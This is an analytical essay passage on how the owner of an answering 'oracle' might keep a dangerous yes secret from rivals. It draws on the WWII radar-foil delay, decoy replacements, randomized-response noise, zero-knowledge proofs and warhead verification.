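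The Germans also had the idea. *Düppel considerations* says they had been testing foil since 1941, although other accounts put their first tests in about 1942. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* says they didn't pursue it because they feared giving the RAF a weapon against German radar. According to the Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")*, neither side was sure that the other knew. Both therefore kept the idea secret from an enemy that already had it.

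The foil worked immediately at Hamburg. A German radar station on Heligoland reported echoes equivalent to 11,000 bombers. The RAF had sent 791 and lost 12, or 1.5%. If a raid of that size would normally have lost 5%, the foil saved about 28 bombers in one night. This gives a rough idea of how much the delay harmed British aircrews, but multiplying the figure by all the raids they flew while waiting would overstate the harm, because the Germans would have adapted. The delay did not harm the people of Hamburg, since the week's attacks killed more than 40,000 civilians there.

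Britain gained something by waiting. It acquired radars with much shorter wavelengths, which it expected to cope with German foil, and the balance of bombing moved in its favour. German bombers dropped their own foil on the night of 7 October, less than eleven weeks after Hamburg. They used it again over London in early 1944, but British fighters often found them anyway. Josef Kammhuber, who had commanded the German night fighters, said after the war that Britain had chosen exactly the right moment. Weapons and Warfare reports his view that German industry could probably have produced large numbers of resistant radars if the foil had appeared earlier, but had almost no capacity to spare by July 1943. This is one general's hindsight, though he knew what his own side could have done.

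The new radars and the growing bomber force justify some of the delay, but the secrecy achieved little because the Germans already knew the idea. By July 1943 Britain no longer needed to know whether they did, because it would gain more than Germany even if both sides used foil. An oracle's owner that waits before acting on a yes should likewise use the time to prepare for rivals having the same capability. If it only waits, it goes without the capability's benefits for every month of delay and can't tell whether its rivals are still ignorant.

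### Asking about the shield

The British might have settled the matter sooner by asking about their own defences, such as "Can our new radar pick out an aircraft among thousands of false echoes?" A yes would have removed the main objection to using foil. A German who overheard this question would have learned less than from a question about foil, because it doesn't reveal how to make false echoes.

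Asking whether a defence works, instead of whether an attack does, doesn't help if the defence faces only one attack. If the answer to "Is this cipher safe against an attacker with $100 million?" is no, then the answer to "Can somebody with $100 million break it?" is yes. The owner needs a question whose answer is fairly harmless either way, such as whether a certain air filter removes 99.9% of particles of a given size. If the answer is no, rivals learn that one model of filter is poor. If it is yes, the answer helps protect people against many airborne germs, whether or not anyone can make a new germ.

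An owner who asks questions of this kind doesn't learn how urgent the threat is, so it may spend far too much or too little. Some weapons also have no good general defence, and a government can't learn much about surviving an atomic bomb by asking about filters.

### Protecting everything on a schedule

An organisation that replaces its encryption every ten years, regardless of the oracle's answer, reveals nothing about that answer. An unexplained early replacement invites people to ask what prompted it. But because the fixed schedule doesn't depend on the answer, the organisation may pay for protection it doesn't need.

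A partial version does use the answer. Suppose an owner has 50 systems that each cost 10 to replace, and a rival knows that exactly one has a hidden weakness. The owner learns from the oracle which one it is.

| What the owner replaces | Cost | Rival's belief about each replaced system |
|---|---|---|
| Only the weak system | 10 | 100% |
| The weak system and ten others chosen at random | 110 | 9.1% |
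| All 50 | 500 | 2% |

With ten decoys, the rival's belief stays just under the 10% that would make a search worthwhile, and the owner spends 390 less than it would on replacing everything. This assumes the rival can study only one system at a time. The decoys must be believable, because a rival will ignore any system that was obviously due for replacement.

Decoys also fail when several owners choose them separately. If two companies learn that the same system is weak and each replaces it along with ten others chosen at random, their lists will share only about three systems. A rival that compares the lists can start with those three. The companies could prevent this by agreeing on a single list, but then more people would know about the weakness.

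### Adding noise to the answer

The owner could instead make the oracle unreliable on purpose. Survey researchers use this method to ask people about embarrassing subjects. Each person secretly tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails, so nobody can be sure whether any one person's yes is true.

An oracle that followed this rule would answer truthfully three times in four, so a yes would have a likelihood ratio of 3 (0.75/0.25).

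| Rival's belief at the start | After one noisy yes | After two, with fresh noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 5.8% | 15.5% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 32.1% |

One noisy yes pushes the rival who starts at 5% above the 10% threshold, but not the rival who starts at 2%. The owner would therefore have to add enough noise to keep its most hopeful rival below the threshold, without knowing what that rival believes. If the oracle randomises each answer separately, anyone can average out the noise by repeating the question. To prevent this, the oracle has to randomise once and give the same answer whenever the question is repeated, even in different words, which is impossible for an oracle with no memory between answers.

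The owner learns as little from the noisy answer as a rival does. If it starts with a 2% estimate that the project is feasible, it also ends at 5.8%, which will rarely justify committing much money. The owner could receive the true answer privately and let only the noisy one circulate, but it would then have to guard the true answer, and rivals could still watch how the owner acts on it.

Noise is more useful when the owner wants a total. Suppose the owner asks about 10,000 possible weapons, of which 200 are feasible. The oracle would say yes to about three-quarters of those 200 and a quarter of the other 9,800, or about 2,600 in all. From that total, the owner can estimate that 200 are feasible, give or take about 90. This is accurate enough to help set a budget for general defences, while a rival that stole the whole list of answers could give each weapon marked yes only a 5.8% chance of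 being feasible. But the owner needs thousands of questions to get this rough estimate, and it never learns which weapons to worry about.

### Proving it without showing how

Sometimes an owner needs to convince someone that its answer is right. A company that has found a weakness in a cipher may want a foreign government to believe it without handing over the attack. A zero-knowledge proof can convince the government that the company has a solution while revealing nothing else about it. Goldwasser and two colleagues introduced the idea in the 1980s.

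Suppose a company knows how to colour a complicated map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and wants to prove this to a ministry:

1. The company swaps the three colours around at random and covers every country.
2. The ministry chooses any border.
3. The company uncovers the countries on either side, which must have different colours.
4. They repeat the process with a new random swap.

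The ministry sees only two different colours each time, and because the company keeps swapping the colours, the ministry can't piece together the whole map. If the company were bluffing, at least one border would have the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, the ministry would have at least a 1% chance of catching the bluff in each round, so the company's chance of surviving 1,000 rounds would be at most about one in 23,000. In practice, computers use encryption to do the covering. Any puzzle whose solution a computer can check can be turned into a map like this, so the method also works for a mathematical proof or a key to a cipher.

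The proof hides the method but makes the yes far more believable. Suppose a rival gives a certain attack a 1 in 1,000 chance of being feasible, then hears a company boast that it has one. If the rival thinks such a boast is ten times as likely to be made when true as when false, its estimate rises to about 1%. A proof that a bluffer could pass only once in 23,000 attempts would instead raise the estimate to about 96%. The rival still wouldn't know how the attack works, but it would have a very good reason to try to find out.

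The company can limit this damage by proving its claim to the ministry directly. A recording of their session would convince nobody else, because the two could have agreed in advance which borders the ministry would choose. A rival that stole the recording would have only the ministry's word that the session was genuine. Versions of the proof that anyone can check without taking part are more convenient to publish, but they would convince every rival at once.

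A zero-knowledge proof of this kind can't show that a new bomb would explode, because no computer can check that from the design alone with the same certainty. In 2014 Glaser and two colleagues proposed a physical version that lets arms inspectors answer a narrower question, whether a warhead matches a genuine one, without learning its design. The owner preloads sets of neutron detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead should produce, and the inspectors choose which set to use with which warhead. When neutrons pass through a genuine warhead, they fill in what is missing, and the detectors show a blank. The test reveals no feasibility answer either, because everyone already knows that such warheads work.
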